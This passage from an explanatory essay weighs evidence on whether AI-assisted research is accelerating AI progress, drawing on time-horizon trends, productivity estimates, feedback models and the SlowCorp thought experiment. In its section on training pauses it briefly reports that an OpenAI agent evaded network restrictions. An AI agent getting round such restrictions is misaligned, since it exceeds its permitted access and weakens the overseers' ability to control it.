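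The twenty million measures total effort, not how fast a single line of research could go. We can calculate that speed from the token count if we know how quickly each system runs. At 100 tokens a second, 500,000 tokens take 83 minutes. A system that never had to wait for an experiment would therefore work nearly six times as fast as a person who does the same work in an eight-hour day.

### Progress multipliers

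Forecasters often describe the effect of AI on research with a progress multiplier, the number of months of human-only progress that a field makes in one calendar month. If the multiplier is 3, a field with AI help makes as much progress in January as it would have made without AI from January through March.

The multiplier converts calendar time into human research time. It is 1 under the sidereal hypothesis, s under the subjective hypothesis, and in between if researchers spend part of each cycle waiting.

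A speedup in software research produces a smaller speedup in AI progress as a whole, because some progress comes from training models with more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that software accounts for 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizons and additional computing power for the rest. If software research went three times as fast and computing power kept growing at its old rate, horizons would grow only 1.9 times as fast.

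The human-only pace is also hard to know once everyone uses AI. A forecaster can extend the trend from earlier years or ask researchers how much slower they would be without AI. Extending the trend assumes it would have continued, while asking researchers relies on their guesses about a way of working they have given up.

### Shorter doubling times

In principle, the two hypotheses are now easy to test. If AI made research twice as fast while computing power, data and human staff stayed fixed, a doubling of software efficiency that used to take eight months would still take eight under the sidereal hypothesis, but only four under the subjective one.

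The doubling time of METR's time horizon for the best models has become shorter. Tadepalli reports that it was 196 days over 2019–2025 (95 per cent interval 162 to 223) but 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). Chan and colleagues put it at about three months since 2024. These figures come from METR's January 2026 estimates. In March METR corrected a modelling problem, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

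Horizons were already growing faster by 2024, as the subjective hypothesis predicts, but that was too early for AI-assisted research to have caused the change. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote only a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025, and AI contributed even less the year before.

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 37 benchmarks into one score and shows the same timing. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch believes a faster trend began in early 2024. Later that year, companies began to release reasoning models, which they train to work through problems step by step, and these probably explain some of the faster growth.

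By May 2026, AI systems were writing over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code, but the index had not visibly sped up again. Using data to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the index had grown about 15 points a year after April 2024. With data to September 2026, it estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024.

If AI had doubled the pace of software research throughout this period, and software accounts for 46 per cent of growth in the index, as in the estimate for time horizons, the index should have risen by about 22 points a year. It rose by less, so either software research didn't become twice as fast or something offset the gain.

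Rising difficulty could have offset any speedup in research from AI, as it could for chips. The speedup might also be too recent to see. AI systems took over most of the coding only in 2025 and 2026, and companies need months to turn better research into a trained and released model. An average over two years would hardly change if research had sped up only in the last six months.

### Computing power, staff and saturated tests

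Other inputs to AI research have grown alongside AI assistance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of their growth rates. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025. The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A steady trend in capabilities could therefore hide slower growth in one input offset by faster growth in another.

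As AI labour has grown, it has taken up more computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Most of the company's research computing used to go to experiments, so adding AI researchers may leave fewer chips for testing ideas.

The gains from a single large training run can also be mistaken for faster research. Todd assessed the signs of acceleration in the spring of 2026 and warned that one striking result on agentic tasks, which a system carries out on its own over many steps, might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. Revenue also seemed to be accelerating, but mainly because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. He thought researchers had become noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed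 up progress much.

METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that level in the spring of 2026. If horizons start to double every month, METR may be unable to detect it with these tasks.

Even a real acceleration could be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe an algorithm with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half of the computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole algorithm becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that part can never make the algorithm more than twice as efficient as it was at the start. Progress can therefore look like the start of an explosion while that part is improving quickly, then stall.

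They also distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI systems learn most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and parts of mathematics. Progress on a benchmark of such tasks could speed up while other abilities improved at their old pace.

### More code and faster research

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count, but it is a poor measure of how fast the research progresses. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If research had sped up as much, a year's progress at the 2024 pace would have taken about six weeks.

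One reason for the difference is that code is often less valuable when it takes little effort to produce. In a comment under a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a reader quotes the author's guess that engineers whose tools write 90 per cent of their code are less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of code of little value. Another reason is that people still have to read the code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

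Controlled studies give a further reason for caution, because people misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether to allow AI tools for each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

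AI systems have improved greatly since that trial, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The developers' misjudgement still matters because most recent figures are self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues list gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers, and about four times from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. They find the sizes of these gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

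AI models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to optimise a program. They do much worse at finding out why a complicated piece of research has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Anthropic has tried to measure automation across all of its model research. It divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each one. The share of work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, and it has not published the individual ratings.

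The jump from 1 to 26 per cent would have only a small direct effect on the pace of research. If AI systems did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The true gain could be larger, because the index leaves out any help that AI gives with the other 74 per cent. It could also be smaller, because AI systems take time to do their work and people take time to supervise them.

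### How much productivity it takes to double progress

Anthropic observed about a fourfold productivity gain from AI but did not find that its overall progress had doubled in pace. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a gain roughly ten times as large, which would be around fortyfold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. The author guesses that making all research staff about five times as fast would double overall progress, and that making them 40 times as fast would increase it far more. He thinks that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, staff would need to be about eight times as fast to double progress.

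These estimates can be compared using the exponent a from earlier, where researchers who run s times as fast make progress s^a times as fast. The exponent is 0 under the sidereal hypothesis and 1 under the subjective one. The last column assumes that software accounts for 46 per cent of progress, so software research has to go 3.2 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

| Estimate | Speed-up needed to double overall progress | Exponent for overall progress | Exponent for software progress |
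|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| AI Futures Project | about 8 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Redwood Research | about 5 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

All three estimates lie well between the two hypotheses. They do not contradict Yudkowsky's model, because everything speeds up in his thought experiment, whereas here only the staff speed up and experiments must share the same chips. The comparison also treats Anthropic's "productivity" as speed. If its staff mainly produced more work in parallel, or took on tasks they would once have skipped, a fourfold gain could mean a much smaller increase in s.

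### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI could permanently double the speed of research without causing any further acceleration. Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI could cause a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs.

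They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. This implies that the returns to research, r, are about 1, so after each doubling of efficiency, research effort must also double for the next one to come as quickly. They also estimate how efficiency affects Epoch's index, and their figures imply that a doubling adds about 4.5 points. The acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain makes AI research about twice as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive per point.

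They estimate from the gains engineers report that each point has added about 9 per cent to productivity since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points make research only about 1.5 times as productive, and the acceleration fades unless outside inputs keep growing. They add that the gain per point has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

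Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, agree that AI has not reached the threshold but expect newer systems to be close to it. They calculate that if r stayed at its central estimates after full automation, each software doubling could take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth at the old pace would take about five weeks.

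This calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data, and the paper describes the evidence on those limits as mixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power. Their results range from easy replacement to almost none, depending on whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on training time and other slow processes, which matter most for the choice between calendar time and researcher time.

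Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. He argues that neither can replace the other, just as no number of first-year students could replace one outstanding researcher. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

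To estimate capability, he combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks. If research tasks have the same distribution of lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. That is more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, which is a return of more than 1. He estimates a return of 1.07, with efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow 2.4-fold.

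When he varied the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases. He stresses that this is not a probability. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which is one of the most likely reasons an explosion would fail.

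The models provide little evidence on whether calendar time or researcher time matters. Tadepalli divides one rate per calendar year by another, so the year cancels and the ratio would be the same in researcher time. He also counts AI labour as the same quantity whether it consists of a few fast systems or many slow ones. A return above 1 would mean that research effort sustains itself, but it would not show whether the speed or the number of systems had contributed more.

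### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland examine the effect of speed by imagining researchers who are slower than people rather than faster. They compare three AI companies that each use the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
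| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | today's mix | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, so each does 50 years of work in one calendar year. Working around the clock accounts for about a factor of three of the speedup, and better coordination accounts for some of the rest.

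Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of the year. They argue that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is twenty times. Anyone who expects fast AI researchers to make little difference has to explain why a company with one week to think would do much worse than one with a year.

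This is a good argument against the sidereal hypothesis, which implies that all three companies would make the same progress. It doesn't support the full subjective hypothesis either, because AutomatedCorp has 50 times the working time, plus more and better staff, but progresses only 20 times as fast. If all the gain came from speed, thinking would take up about 97 per cent of the research cycle. Since staff numbers and quality also contribute, the implied share is lower.

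Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the two steps might differ. People need days to get started, so a week leaves them little time for useful work. A few brilliant researchers may matter a great deal, while thousands more add little. Companies may also have balanced their spending on staff and chips, so that losing staff hurts more than gaining them helps, just as a farmer loses most of the wheat with a hundredth of the usual water but gains little with a hundred times as much.

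They reply that AI research has already adapted to a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power since 2012, so today's balance is unlikely to be special. They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than us and are deciding whether to automate their research. The aliens could just as easily claim that the gains from speed stop at their own level.

The reply about computing power is weaker than it looks. Experiments have grown along with the largest models, so researchers may not be able to run many more experiments near the frontier than they could in 2012. If the number of these experiments is the bottleneck, it is still unknown how much it would limit faster researchers. SlowCorp would also suffer from using methods designed for companies with far more staff time per chip, while AutomatedCorp would not gain from using methods designed for companies with far less. The comparison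 therefore makes a large speed-up plausible but doesn't give good grounds for any particular number.

### What researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about what follows automation. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, including academics and staff of the leading companies. Seventeen described much the same path to automation, in which AI first speeds up people's work, then takes over parts of projects under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. One academic expected that at the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people.

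Their predictions diverged after that point, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at companies. Company staff may know more about the latest systems, but they have more reason to believe in them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample cannot show how common either view is. The interviews took place before AI systems did most of the coding.

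Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. One reason was that chips are scarce and AI research is an unusually valuable use of them. If this happens, outsiders will see the results of faster research late, if at all. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already considers the public evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research, because that evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

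### Training pauses as natural experiments

Pauses in AI development might seem to avoid these difficulties, since they stop some kinds of work while calendar time passes. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. In late September, after one of its agents evaded network restrictions, the company said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

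The August pause was too short to show up in public data. Epoch's index rises 14 or 15 points a year, or about 0.6 points in two weeks, and its score for a single model has differed by 0.4 points between editions. OpenAI's competitors also kept working, so the best score in the field could continue to rise.

Even a longer pause in training would not separate the effects of researcher time from those of calendar time, because researchers can keep thinking, reading and planning while training is stopped. A slowdown would show that progress needs training runs, which nobody doubts. If OpenAI caught up quickly afterwards, its staff might have prepared better experiments during the pause, or the company might have given the delayed runs more chips.

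The September pause is more promising, because it also covered tool use. If it took the best AI assistants away from OpenAI's researchers, the same people had to work more slowly for a while. The company could compare how many experiments they designed and useful improvements they found before, during and after the pause. But it would have to allow for staff who moved to safety work, older models that remained available, and experiments that the pause prevented. A pause prompted by a dangerous incident also changes what people work on.

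A deliberate experiment would avoid most of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of research labour and computing power for experiments, and that varying AI labour instead of human labour could save money. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

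A company could also compare the effects of AI assistants' speed and number, as in the experiment with four chip industries, by giving some teams a few fast assistants and others many slow ones. Every team would need the same model, total token output and budget for experiments.
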